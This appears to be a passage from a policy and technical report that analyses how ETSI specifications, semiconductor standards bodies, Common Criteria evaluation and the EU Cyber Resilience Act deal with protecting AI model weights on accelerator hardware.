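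The minimal system is a weaker part of the design because Annex D recommends using the BMC for it, but the specification sets no separate requirements for BMC firmware. An intruder who took over the BMC would then control the tool meant to remove intruders.

A platform can conform without any of these components because Annex B is informative. The document's change history shows that the drafters made this decision late, moving the material from a numbered clause into the annex in January 2026 and replacing "shall" with "should" throughout it in March. The specification's scope still refers to components "to be implemented in the platform", but ETSI's announcement (2026) describes them as recommended, which matches the final text.

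### Setting up a confidential computing environment

Annex C, also informative, gives a procedure for joining a protected environment on the host to one on the accelerator:

1. An administrator requests a new environment.
2. The platform's security management module checks, for example, that enough resources are free and that the administrator has permission.
3. The host's protected environment measures the host side and sets up its part.
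4. It asks the accelerator's protected environment to do the same.
5. The accelerator measures its own side and sets up its part.
6. The accelerator sends its measurements to the host.
7. The host verifies them, using local or remote attestation.
8. If the security policy calls for encryption, the two sides agree on a shared key.
9. The host tells the management module that the environment is ready.

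An application on the host can then send data to the accelerator. The host either encrypts the data or marks it for isolated transmission, and the accelerator restores it to its original form. Encryption corresponds roughly to the H100's staging buffer. The marking resembles TDISP's trusted packets, but TDISP works together with PCIe link encryption. With marking alone, someone probing the wiring could read the weights.

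Under Annex D, only the owner of the environment should be able to use it, not the administrators of the operating system and hypervisor. The steps in Annex C don't quite achieve this. They begin with an administrator's request and end with a message to the platform's own management software, and the model's owner never receives a signed report. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, by contrast, an outside key service checks the report before it releases the key. Without such a check, the owner has to trust the operator's claim that the environment exists. A supplier could add one, since Annex B includes a software module for remote attestation.

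Annex C also doesn't connect the key exchange in step 8 to the identity that the host has just verified. ETSI gives Diffie-Hellman as an example of a key exchange method, but plain Diffie-Hellman lets two parties create a shared secret without showing either of them who the other is. An attacker on the link could therefore pass on the accelerator's genuine measurements in step 6 and then substitute their own keys in step 8. SPDM prevents this by having the device sign the key exchange.

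### Keys that work on only one accelerator

For encrypted storage, the specification refers back to the 2023 framework, which recommends three layers of keys. With E(key, data) meaning data encrypted under a key, the platform stores:

E(hardware unique key, tenant's key)

E(tenant's key, model's key)

E(model's key, model)

Each tenant can unlock only its own models, and the key at the top never leaves the hardware's protection.

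A model's owner can also tie the model's decryption to a particular accelerator. A management server sends the model's key to the accelerator's protected environment, which encrypts it with the accelerator's unique key. When an application loads the model, the accelerator decrypts the model's key and sends it to a decryption module on the host, which decrypts the model.

This is useful for a company that installs a model in a customer's factory, because someone who copies the encrypted file to another machine cannot open it. However, in ETSI's example the decryption module runs in the same container as the application, so both the key and the decrypted model are in the host's memory. An administrator of the authorized machine could read them there unless the container ran inside a TEE.

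### What is mandatory and what is recommended

The table below covers the provisions in the specification's main clauses that bear on hardware.

| Subject | Mandatory ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ports | Disable external interfaces such as debug ports after manufacture; allow only authorised access through physical interfaces | – |
| Start-up | Support and use secure boot | – |
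| Model integrity | – | Be able to check a model before inference |
| Storage and transmission | Keep models and datasets confidential; exchange data only with authenticated and authorised parties | Support decryption that works only with a designated accelerator |
| Processing | Provide isolated environments that prevent unauthorised access and ensure data integrity | Protect the connection between CPU and accelerator by encryption, isolation or both |
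| Sharing an accelerator | Reserve each tenant's resources for that tenant; enforce quotas | Isolate tenants in hardware instead of software |
| Tenants' knowledge of each other | Prevent access to another tenant's content | Make it difficult to infer that another tenant exists |
| Accelerators used remotely | Separate the traffic, for instance by network isolation | – |
| Accelerator health | – | Monitor temperature, power and similar readings; slow down or move work if something is wrong |
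| Recovery | During training, detect faults at chip, server and network level and resume afterwards | Have a safe mode that can restore the platform |
| Records of how a model was made | Provide and protect the keys that authenticate the records, if the platform offers this service | Offer the service; use hardware to derive and protect the keys |

The table does not show that, in the text, the detailed requirements on sharing an accelerator come directly after the labels "EXAMPLE 1" and "EXAMPLE 2". This is presumably a formatting error, but a supplier could argue that the requirements are only illustrations. The supplier would still have to provide isolated environments and an isolation service, because those general duties are outside the examples.

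The rule on physical ports most likely refers to debug ports, as does the standard ETSI cites here. Read literally, the rule would disable every external interface, including the ones the server needs to work. But the next requirement, on controlling access through "the physical interface", makes sense only if some ports stay open.

EN 303 645 is ETSI's baseline security standard for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers, and TS 104 033 applies its requirements to AI platforms as well. One of these requires a hard-coded device identity used for security to resist physical, electrical and software tampering, which could matter a great deal for accelerators. But TS 104 033 lists EN 303 645 among its informative references, which it describes as "not required for conformance". ETSI would have to settle whether the requirements are binding on AI platforms before an assessor could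 enforce the tamper-resistance rule.

No provision covers the links between accelerators. The rule on data in transit applies to traffic "to and from the platform", and Annex B allows a platform to be a whole cluster of servers. An operator could therefore treat traffic between GPUs as internal and leave it unencrypted, even when it passes between machines.

### A server with secure boot and software-only isolation

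A hypothetical cloud company uses an eight-GPU server to serve models for two tenants. The server checks firmware signatures at start-up, and its debug ports are closed. The tenants run in separate containers and take turns on the same GPUs. The server encrypts its disks and uses TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, for outside traffic. It produces no attestation reports, sends weights over PCIe unencrypted and runs with error correction off.

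| Provision | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled debug ports (shall) | Ports closed | Met |
| Secure boot (shall) | Checks signatures | Met |
| Confidential storage and outside traffic (shall) | Encrypted disks, TLS | Met |
| Isolated environments and reserved resources (shall) | Containers and scheduling software | Met, if the software has no exploitable flaw |
| Quotas (shall) | Limits set in the scheduler | Met |
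| Hardware-based isolation (should) | None | Not followed |
| Protected CPU–accelerator connection (should) | Unencrypted PCIe | Not followed |
| Decryption tied to an accelerator (should) | Any machine with the key can decrypt | Not followed |
| Integrity check before inference (should) | None | Not followed |

The server can conform to TS 104 033 if it also meets the requirements that have little to do with hardware, such as those on logs and user accounts. An administrator could still read both tenants' weights from main memory. If left unpatched, the flaw that Wiz found in NVIDIA's container software would let one tenant take over the host and reach the other's data.

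The specification gives some support for treating an administrator's access as authorized, since it limits access to the isolation service to a restricted group "including administrators". It also recommends hardware isolation "instead of" software isolation, which would make little sense if software isolation were never enough. A strict assessor might still consider an administrator's access "unauthorized" and therefore forbidden by the rule on isolated environments.

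If the company replaced this server with one that uses NVIDIA's confidential mode and gives each tenant whole GPUs, the new server would follow more of the recommendations, but both servers would formally conform. A customer who wants the better server has to write the recommendations into the contract.

### How the specification deals with known attacks

The specification does not mention error-correcting memory, refresh management or the input-output memory management unit. If one tenant can flip bits in another's memory, the platform has failed to ensure data integrity, so in principle it does not conform. But the text gives an assessor no reason to test for this, so a vulnerable card such as the A6000 could pass a documentation review. The recommended check before inference would also miss bits that flip after the model has loaded. ETSI's 2023 threat list does include an attacker who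 changes a model in memory, but it does not name bit flips as a method.

ETSI's threat analysis doesn't make clear whether memory-bus attacks are in scope. It excludes complete physical takeover but includes attackers who read a model from memory. An attacker who inserts an interposer on the memory bus reads memory by physical means, but doesn't need to destroy or take over the whole platform.

ETSI's two earlier reports describe a protected environment as one secure against eavesdropping, replay and alteration. Intel's current servers would not meet that description against an attacker with an interposer, who can replay memory traffic. The 2026 specification does not define the term, which leaves unclear whether those servers would qualify. It also expands the abbreviation HMEE inconsistently, using "Enclave" for the final letter in one place and "Environment" in another.

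The specification has no provision on leakage through power use or electromagnetic emissions. The closest it comes is recommending that tenants should find it difficult to infer one another's existence. If tenants shared the GeForce cards on which a spying program could recognise other users' applications from memory pauses, those cards would not meet this recommendation.

ETSI's 2022 survey warned that attackers could induce errors through the circuits that adjust a chip's voltage and speed, and its 2023 framework named fault injection against GPUs as a threat to training. The 2026 specification no longer mentions deliberate faults, though it requires platforms to recover an interrupted training run. Recovery helps when a fault stops the run, but if a fault silently alters the weights, the platform may save them in its backup.

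TS 104 033 also has no requirement on where a chip came from, although the 2022 survey devoted a chapter to finding Trojans and counterfeit chips. The standard's "model bill of materials", a record of what went into a model, can list the datasets, the earlier models and the training server, but it need not include the server's chips or who made them.

### For and against technology-neutral wording

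Much of this vagueness comes from describing results instead of particular technologies, which there are good reasons to do. ETSI published its framework five months before the first GPU with confidential computing shipped. Detailed rules based on the H100 would have described a staging buffer that newer systems can avoid. A rule requiring a TEE on the accelerator would have excluded Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, as elsiejang1 described them in early 2026. Describing results also lets a small edge device and a rack of 72 GPUs meet the same requirement in different ways, and lets suppliers replace a method that attackers have broken without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

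The drawback is that a requirement may be too loose to test. "Secure boot" could mean checking every device's firmware with quantum-resistant signatures, or checking only the host's boot loader with a 1024-bit RSA key. The specification doesn't state which devices the check must cover, how strong the signature must be, or whether the chip must reject old firmware with known flaws. Two suppliers could sell very different products and both claim conformity, and the cheaper product would have an advantage with buyers who looked only at the claim.

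The case against technology neutrality is stronger for TS 104 033, though neutrality is only part of the problem. A requirement can leave the choice of technology open and still specify which attacker the hardware must withstand and what evidence the supplier must produce. For example, it could require that a program with ordinary privileges be unable to change another tenant's memory, and that the supplier publish the tests it ran. This would cover Rowhammer on any type of memory without naming it. TS 104 033 lists the threats needed to write such requirements, but its requirements seldom specify an attacker's abilities and never specify a test.

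### What EN 304 223 adds

ETSI's baseline standard for AI models and systems, EN 304 223 (ETSI, 2025), sets out 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. The duties fall mainly on the organisations that develop models, operate systems or control data. None of the provisions names a hardware feature.

Some of the requirements still affect hardware indirectly. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall" put proportionate protections in place. For a leading model, a customer could reasonably argue that this includes confidential computing, but the standard lets the developer decide what is proportionate. Organisations also have to assess the AI-specific risks of external components, and an accelerator could count as one. The supply-chain rule, however, requires secure processes only for software.

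Developers must also release cryptographic hashes of the model components they make available to others, so that recipients can verify them. TS 104 033 complements this requirement, but it only recommends that the platform be able to check a model before using it. If the operator ignores the recommendation, a substituted model could go into service even though the correct hash was available.

TS 104 033 links its clauses to the provisions of EN 304 223 in an annex. It gives the platform the role of "system operator", which EN 304 223 defines as a business or organisation. A platform can't carry out an organisation's duties, so an operator still has to work out which of those duties its equipment helps with. TS 104 216 gives guidance on assessing AI systems against EN 304 223.

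EN 304 223 has a wider reach than a technical specification because it is a European Standard, which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt, withdrawing any conflicting standards. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation. ETSI says TS 104 033 supports compliance with laws including the EU AI Act, which a later section covers.

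### ISO/IEC and ITU-T

The international standards that ETSI cites add little on chips. TS 104 033 cites one ISO/IEC standard, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. EN 304 223 cites ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terminology, and ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls for guarding, maintaining and disposing of equipment, but it does not specify security features for accelerators. An operator can use it to control access to the building and the machines, which deals with some of the physical attackers that TS 104 033 leaves out.

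ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunication agency, is at an earlier stage. ITU's *Artificial intelligence security standardization strategies* (2025) describes a planned report on securing AI and using AI for security. Its summary does not mention hardware. In April 2025 the work was still under study and was due to be finished by the end of that year.

A newer ITU project may address hardware security more directly. ITU's *Proposal for new work item X.sra-eAI* (2026), which its security study group received in June, concerns technical requirements for assessing the security risks of AI on edge devices. These devices are often on customers' premises, where an attacker may have physical access to the hardware for days, so a thorough assessment would have to consider the physical attacks that ETSI's specification largely leaves out.

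## How semiconductor standards bodies divide the work

ETSI's specification requires secure boot and tenant isolation, but other organisations write the standards for the chips, links and memory that provide them. Most are consortia, in which companies that build or buy the technology agree on a common design, and the rest are formal standards bodies, in which countries vote.

### Who decides, and who can read the result

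The newest of these consortia, UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), was founded in March 2022 and standardises the links between chiplets, small chips that a designer combines in one package. The formal standards bodies are the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its joint committee with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC.

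| Body | Subject | Who takes part | Who can read the texts | Who approves them | Does it test products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEDEC | Memory chips | Companies | Anyone who registers, though some texts cost money | Committee ballot, then the board | No |
| PCI-SIG | Links between processors and devices | Companies | Members; others have to buy them | Members' review, then the board | Yes, with a public list of products that passed |
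| DMTF | Messages between devices | Companies | Anyone, free | Working group, then the board | It offers a test tool but no certificate |
| Trusted Computing Group | Roots of trust | Companies | Anyone, free | Working group, then the board | It certifies TPMs |
| Open Compute Project | Data-centre hardware | Companies and individuals | Anyone, free | Project group, then a steering committee | Approved firms review firmware |
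| UCIe | Links between chiplets | Companies | Anyone, on request | Working groups, then the board | It specifies tests for the link |
| SEMI | Chip factories and equipment | Anyone who registers | Buyers | Committee ballot | No, customers and laboratories do |
| Accellera | Chip design data | Companies | Anyone, free | Working group, then the board | No |
| IEEE | Chip design and testing methods | Individuals and companies | Buyers, though some texts are free | Ballot with at least 75% in favour | Not for the texts relevant here |
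| IEC, ISO/IEC | Semiconductors; information security | National bodies | Buyers | One vote per country | No, laboratories do |
| CEN-CENELEC | European standards | National bodies | Buyers | Weighted national vote | No, laboratories do |

A company's influence in a consortium depends on its type of membership. HPCwire's *UCIe Consortium Incorporates, Nvidia and Alibaba Round Out Board* (2022) describes three levels in the UCIe Consortium. Promoters make up the board, contributors pay $10,000 a year and can join the working groups, and adopters see only the final specification. The founders fixed the board's membership for four years to keep it stable. According to the UCIe Consortium's *Become A Member*, only the two lower levels are open to new members. The CXL Consortium, which standardises a link for sharing memory between processors and devices, has similar rules and charges adopters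 nothing.

The fee is trivial for a chip maker. The restriction on drafts matters more because independent researchers usually see a specification only when it is finished, and by then companies are already designing products around it and design flaws are expensive to correct.

DMTF is more open with its finished texts. Its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) allows members and non-members to reproduce DMTF specifications with attribution, but warns that using them may require a licence for third-party patents.

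In the formal bodies, a company works through its national committee. An ISO/IEC draft normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Security standards come from a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27. Its 2022 *Overview of SC 27 Structure, Members and Work Programme* describes the subcommittee's mission as serving organisations of every size, governments and society as a whole.

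CENELEC has a newer committee for "trusted chips", TC 47X. CENELEC's *CLC/TC 47X Business Plan* traces the committee to an EU-funded project on certifying the security, authenticity and reliability of chips. The committee also adopts IEC standards that have little to do with security, such as one listed in iTeh Standards' *CLC/TC 47X* on packing and shipping components that moisture can damage.

### Five properties and their standards

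The table below lists the specifications that cover each hardware property. It also includes the IETF, whose meetings and texts are open to anyone.

| Property | Body | Specification | How someone checks a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and boot state | Trusted Computing Group | TPM 2.0 | Functional tests and a security evaluation |
| Identity and boot state | Trusted Computing Group | DICE | The vendor's own tests |
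| Identity and boot state | Open Compute Project | Caliptra | Public design and code; firmware review |
| Identity and boot state | DMTF | SPDM | Free test tool |
| Identity and boot state | IETF | RATS, EAT | Implementers try their products together |
| Protection in use | PCI-SIG | IDE, TDISP | Compatibility tests, which are not a security evaluation |
| Protection in use | UCIe | UCIe 4.0 | Link tests, which are not a security evaluation |
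| Memory integrity | JEDEC | DDR5, GDDR7, HBM4 | Tests by vendors and buyers |
| Physical attack and leakage | ISO/IEC | 15408, 17825, 19790 | Laboratory evaluation |
| Trustworthy manufacture | SEMI | E187, E191, T26 | Customers' audits and outside laboratories |
| Trustworthy manufacture | Accellera, IEEE | SA-EDI, P3164 | No established check |

Identity has the most specifications, and they mostly fit together because each covers a different stage of attestation.

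Memory integrity has much weaker checks. JEDEC specifies refresh management and per-row counting, but no body in the table tests whether a finished GPU resists Rowhammer. University researchers have done that testing on cards they rented or bought.

No standards body covers side-channel leakage from the circuits that multiply weights, since ISO/IEC 17825 applies only to cryptographic modules. The table also omits NVIDIA's NVLink because NVIDIA controls its specification. Buyers have to rely on NVIDIA's description of how the link encrypts traffic.

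UCIe 4.0 may make responsibility for memory less clear. It adds a standard link between a processor and a "memory logic" chiplet, using existing memory technologies. JEDEC would still define the memory chips, while UCIe would define the path to them. If the circuit that counts row activations moves into the new chiplet, designers will need both standards to work out which component has to stop Rowhammer.

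### One GPU session through five bodies' texts

Suppose that a GPU follows open specifications throughout and a key service wants to check it before releasing a model's key.

1. The GPU starts, hashes its firmware and derives its keys by the Trusted Computing Group's DICE rules. If the designers used Caliptra, the root of trust also follows an Open Compute Project specification.
2. The CPU contacts the GPU through a mailbox that PCI-SIG defines for PCIe devices.
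3. The CPU uses the mailbox to send DMTF's SPDM messages. The GPU returns its certificates and signed measurements.
4. The two sides open an encrypted SPDM session. Inside it they exchange PCI-SIG's own messages, which set the link's encryption keys and lock the GPU's configuration.
5. Software in the virtual machine puts the evidence into an IETF token and sends it to the key service, which checks it and releases the key.
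6. The weights arrive in GPU memory built to a JEDEC standard.

The key service relies on specifications from four standards bodies before it releases the key, and the safety of the weights then depends on those of a fifth. SPDM can report a device's settings as well as its firmware hashes, but the vendor chooses which settings to include. Even if every specification is followed, a GPU with error correction off could therefore pass every check and then hold the weights in memory that an attacker can corrupt.

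The standards also depend on one another, so a flaw in SPDM could undermine PCI-SIG's TDISP. Hot Chips' *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) places SPDM and another DMTF protocol in the management layer of a chiplet system. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0* (Benavides and Wagh, 2025) describes CXL 4.0 as building on PCIe 7.0, which PCI-SIG had published five months earlier. CXL takes part of its link encryption from PCIe, so a weakness like the three PCI-SIG disclosed in December 2025 may need correcting in both standards.

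Improvements spread just as slowly. For example, SPDM's quantum-resistant signatures protect a session only when the GPU, the CPU's software and the verifier all support the new version. Nobody in this chain is responsible for publishing a tested combination of versions, so each server maker or cloud company has to find one.

### What happens when chiplets don't trust one another

NVIDIA's B200 contains two large processor dies and several stacks of memory in one package. NVIDIA designed both dies and the link between them, so there is little need to protect the dies from each other. That need may grow as companies combine chiplets from different suppliers. By 2022, NVIDIA was already offering customers a way to connect semi-custom chips to its own, according to HPCwire.

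Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, warn that protections such as Intel's SGX do not extend across chiplet boundaries. One attack they describe exploits cache coherence, the system that keeps several processors' copies of the same data consistent. When a processor needs data, it may check the other chiplets for a newer copy. The operating system does not handle these checks, so it cannot apply its permissions to them. A malicious chiplet can reply with false data for memory it is not allowed to access, and the processor accepts that data as current.

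A malicious chiplet can also learn how another chiplet uses memory without sending any forbidden message, by observing the pattern of delays in its own traffic. A slowdown probably means that another chiplet is using the shared network. Language models move weights and intermediate results in very regular patterns, which Knechtel and colleagues suggest an attacker could use to reconstruct a model's structure or steal its weights. They call the security of accelerators with chiplets from several vendors "a critical and unaddressed security gap". They do not report an attack on such an accelerator, so the danger to weights is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

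One proposed defence is built into an active interposer, a layer of silicon that sits beneath the chiplets and contains circuits as well as wires. It is unrelated to the boards of the same name that attackers plug into memory slots. The chiplets can communicate only through the interposer, which a trusted factory could make with an older process. Monitors in the interposer block every request that the security policy does not allow. Separate checkers compare coherence messages with the operating system's permissions, and can restrict a request meant for every chiplet to those permitted to receive it.

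The defence appears to reduce performance only modestly, by about 4% on average. Knechtel and colleagues also report a 3.2% reduction in total power compared with an unprotected design. But these figures come from studies of research designs, and a commercial accelerator moves far more data. The defence also shifts trust to the interposer's designer and factory, so somebody has to check both.

UCIe instead builds protection into the link and its management. In *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, Das Sharma, the consortium's chair, describes a "management director" in one chiplet that discovers and configures the others and acts as the root of trust for managing the package. This whole system is optional for conformance to UCIe 2.0.

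Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter (2025), in *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures*, list further features, including support for authentication and AES encryption. They also count scrambling, which mixes the data with a repeating pattern, as a defence against probing. This protection is weak because anyone can find the pattern in the specification and reverse the mixing. The main purpose of scrambling is to keep the electrical signal clean.

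UCIe 4.0, published on 12 November 2026, comes closer to what an AI package needs. According to the press release in TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*, it lets a system obtain trusted reports of each chiplet's state and protects management messages sent in either direction between chiplets from alteration. This should make it harder for a counterfeit chiplet to pose as a genuine one. The new integrity protection covers management messages but not the weights and results that cross the main link.

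An open chiplet market needs more than standards for links and security reports. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play* describes others, from package descriptions to system architectures, and predicts that such a market would almost certainly fail without them.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Compatibility tests check whether two products work together, but determining whether a product resists attack requires a security evaluation. The best-established evaluation method is Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408.

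The vendor first writes a security target, which defines the part of the product under evaluation, the attackers it should resist and the functions that stop them. It can base this on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a type of product, such as a smart card. A laboratory studies the design and tries to break it. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

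Certificates carry an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory looked, so an EAL4 chip is not necessarily stronger than an EAL2 chip. A separate five-step scale, AVA_VAN, describes the attackers that the product withstood. To place an attack on it, the laboratory adds up points:

difficulty = time + expertise + knowledge of the product + access + equipment

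As an illustration, take a memory-bus attack that needs an expert, up to two weeks, public information and specialised equipment. The points follow the general Common Criteria scale, but the choice of values is hypothetical:

| Factor | Outsider facing a guarded building | Operator of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 10 | 0 |
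| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 12 |

A product whose easiest attack scores 22 can reach the fourth step of the scale, but with a score of 12 it can reach only the second. The chip and the attack are the same in both columns, so a buyer needs to know which attacker the evaluation assumed. The vendor can also exclude physical attackers from the security target, as Intel and AMD exclude them from their threat models, and then the evaluation doesn't count this attack.

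The EU has run a Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, since February 2025. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" for the first two AVA_VAN steps and "high" for the other three. The product in the example could therefore qualify for "high" when the attacker is the outsider, but only for "substantial" when the attacker is the operator.

Common Criteria has worked best for small chips with a narrow purpose. The Trusted Computing Group requires a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4, with some additions, before it certifies a TPM. A CENELEC working group under TC 47X is adapting existing protection profiles for smart cards and secure elements (small tamper-resistant chips that hold keys) to European law. iTeh Standards' *WG 03* lists the group's draft, prEN 18330:2026, which covers the chip and its general-purpose software but not the applications that run on them. The draft could suit the part of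 an AI server that holds keys, but it was not written for large processors that hold model weights.

### SESIP and firmware review

SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, is a lighter method for connected devices. GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips, developed it, and it became the European standard EN 17927 in 2023. Of its five levels, the lowest relies mainly on the vendor's own assessment, the second adds attacks by a laboratory that has no inside knowledge, and the third lets the laboratory study the source code. The top level requires resistance to highly capable attackers.

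A device maker can reuse the SESIP certificate of a chip it buys instead of paying for the same tests again. Several microcontrollers have them. Reusing certificates would suit an accelerator in a camera better than a rack of GPUs, whose security depends heavily on drivers, host processors and links outside the chip.

The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme reviews only firmware. A vendor hires one of the programme's approved security firms, which examines the source code and writes a short public report containing the hash of the firmware it reviewed. A verifier can compare this hash with the one in a device's attestation report.

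When outside reviewers have read the source code behind a firmware hash, the verifier depends less on the vendor. The reviewers can still miss flaws, and they do not check the silicon. Each new firmware release also has a new hash, so an operator who insists on reviewed firmware may have to delay an urgent fix until it is reviewed.

No whole data-centre accelerator appears to have a Common Criteria or SESIP certificate at any level. One likely reason is that a certificate applies to a particular version of a product and a thorough evaluation can take many months, while NVIDIA releases a new generation about every year. Customers have also bought every accelerator they could get without asking for a certificate. An evaluation limited to the root of trust would be much quicker and would cover the keys, but a buyer could easily assume that the resulting certificate also covers the weights.

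### Nearly 5,000 standards

The *Report on Landscape and gap analysis of standards in semiconductor and chip technologies* surveys how well semiconductor standards cover the field. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that follows digital standards, published it in October 2025 with two other EU-funded projects: ICOS, which works on international cooperation, and ALLPROS.eu, the secretariat of a European industry alliance. The report is available on the research archive Zenodo.

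The projects' working group collected almost 5,000 standards from around the world in a table and sorted them by its own criteria. Half of the report describes the major standards and gives statistics, and the other half looks for missing standards that new working groups could write. Overall, the report concludes that standards bodies should develop more texts together, which would shorten the work and bring the results closer to EU policy.

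The launch webinar on 23 October divided the gaps into three groups: the applications of chips, the technology itself, and harmonised standards, which EU law refers to. Neither security nor AI has its own group, though StandICT.eu lists both among the fields that chips support. The speaker on harmonised standards was Karim Tobich, a member of SC 27, so much of the security analysis probably belongs in that group.

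A count of this size is useful for finding subjects that nobody has covered. It is less useful for judging protection, because it counts a standard for packing components the same as one for attestation and doesn't show whether products follow either. Many of the mechanisms in an AI server already have a specification, but there is no test that they resist attack and no document that explains how they fit together. A table of separate standards is unlikely to reveal these gaps. ICOS finished in March 2026 with recommendations on cooperation with other chip-making countries, according to AENEAS's *ICOS final recommendations to strengthen the European position* (2026).

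American surveys give security a higher priority. At a 2023 summit with more than 600 participants, NIST recorded five priorities for semiconductor standards, including chiplets and the security and resilience of supply chains. ANSI's *Mapping the Semiconductors and Microelectronics Standards Landscape* (2026) still listed supply-chain security, part tracing and interoperable design rules as gaps. It mentions AI as an opportunity for innovation in semiconductors, but neither list includes protecting the chips that run AI.

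### Consortium standards and formal standards

Consortia develop standards faster than formal bodies such as ISO and IEC. UCIe went from version 1.0 to 4.0 in under five years, while ISO/IEC 17825, the test for leakage, took eight years to reach its second edition. The people who write consortium standards also tend to be the engineers who will build the products, so they know what a chip can do and what a feature will cost. Futurium's *Guiding Principles for US EU Semi Standardisation Cooperation* (2022) likewise describes advantages in industry standards where requirements change quickly, and recommends that EU-US cooperation protect their position.

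The engineers who write these standards work for companies that would have to pay for stronger protection. This may help explain why so many security features are optional, including UCIe's management system and DDR5's per-row counting, though wanting to support cheap products is also a reasonable motive. A hospital whose records pass through a GPU has no practical way to argue for making these features mandatory.

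Formal bodies let such users take part through national committees, and they send drafts out for wider comment. Legislators can also cite formal standards more easily, because a recognised public process has approved them. Formal bodies can move faster when a law sets a deadline. For example, in April 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *CEN, CENELEC and ETSI Work Programme* (2025) listed a general cybersecurity standard that had only just become an official project, with adoption due by 30 August 2026.

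Wider consultation has limits in practice because following a committee for years takes money and expertise. Many national delegates therefore come from the same large companies. Readers also usually have to buy the finished standard, whereas DMTF and the Trusted Computing Group publish theirs for free.

Formal standards bodies often adopt standards that industry consortia wrote. Accellera passes mature design standards to IEEE, GlobalPlatform's SESIP became a European standard, and ISO/IEC adopted TPM 2.0 as ISO/IEC 11889 in 2015. Adoption gives formal standing only to a fixed version of the text. The Trusted Computing Group has revised TPM 2.0 several times since 2015, so a contract that cites that year's ISO/IEC edition specifies an older design.

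For AI hardware, it makes sense to let consortia design the security mechanisms, because they can fix a protocol within months of an attack. Formal bodies are better placed to define which attackers a chip must resist and how it is tested, because vendors shouldn't write their own tests and these definitions change more slowly than the chips. Common Criteria and TPM certification already divide the work this way for TPMs, which cost a few dollars each.

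## Laws that require security features in chips

Suppliers can ignore standards such as TS 104 033 and Common Criteria unless a law or a customer requires compliance. European Union law now sets security requirements for most chips sold there. In December 2026, the US Congress was also close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up.

### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

The most direct way to make a standard compulsory is to cite it in a binding rule. US federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use modules that meet FIPS 140-3, a NIST standard that takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790. The rule applies to government procurement, so vendors can still sell other modules to private customers. Export controls impose requirements through licences, which let a company ship a product abroad only if it meets the government's conditions.

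EU law often sets broad goals, such as preventing unauthorised access, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards written by standards bodies. A maker that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a maker that uses another method has to show that it works, sometimes to an outside assessor. Following the standard is usually the cheapest way to bring a product to market.

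A standards body cannot create a harmonised standard on its own, as ETSI (2025) points out in a report on the EU AI Act. The EU has to request the standard and later cite it in its Official Journal. TS 104 033 cannot qualify in its present form because it is a Technical Specification, not a European Standard. A supplier can offer it as evidence of good practice, but gets no presumption of conformity from it.

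### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including chips sold as separate components. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

From that date, a maker must assess the risks of each new product. Where relevant to those risks, the maker must protect data, block unauthorised access, limit exposed interfaces and provide security updates. It must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

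Two of these duties could change how vendors sell accelerators. A product must have secure default settings, and it must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning ones an attacker could use in practical operating conditions. GPUThor meets that definition more easily than TEE.fail because the attacker needs only permission to run programs on the GPU. A company still selling an affected card in 2028 would have trouble justifying error correction that is off by default. The input-output memory management unit is usually controlled by a BIOS setting, so the server maker would be responsible for that default.

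The reporting duty already covers products sold earlier. Once a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A laboratory demonstration of GPUThor does not trigger the duty, but using it to attack a cloud customer would.

### Product classes and who checks them

All covered products must meet the same security requirements, but a product's class determines who must check that it does. In the table below, a notified body is an independent assessor that a national government has approved.

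| Class | Chips and similar hardware in it | How the maker shows conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything the Act does not list | Its own assessment |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, application-specific chips (ASICs) and programmable chips (FPGAs), all "with security-related functionalities" | Its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards, or has a suitable EU certificate; otherwise a notified body |
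| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | A notified body, or an EU certificate at level "substantial" or higher |
| Critical | Smart cards, secure elements and hardware with sealed security boxes | An EU certificate if the European Commission makes one compulsory; otherwise as for class II |

If NVIDIA sells a GPU with a root of trust to a data-centre company in Germany, the Act covers the GPU because it is a product on the EU market. A TPU that Google installs in its own data centre and rents out by the hour is probably outside the Act, because the customer buys a service rather than a chip.

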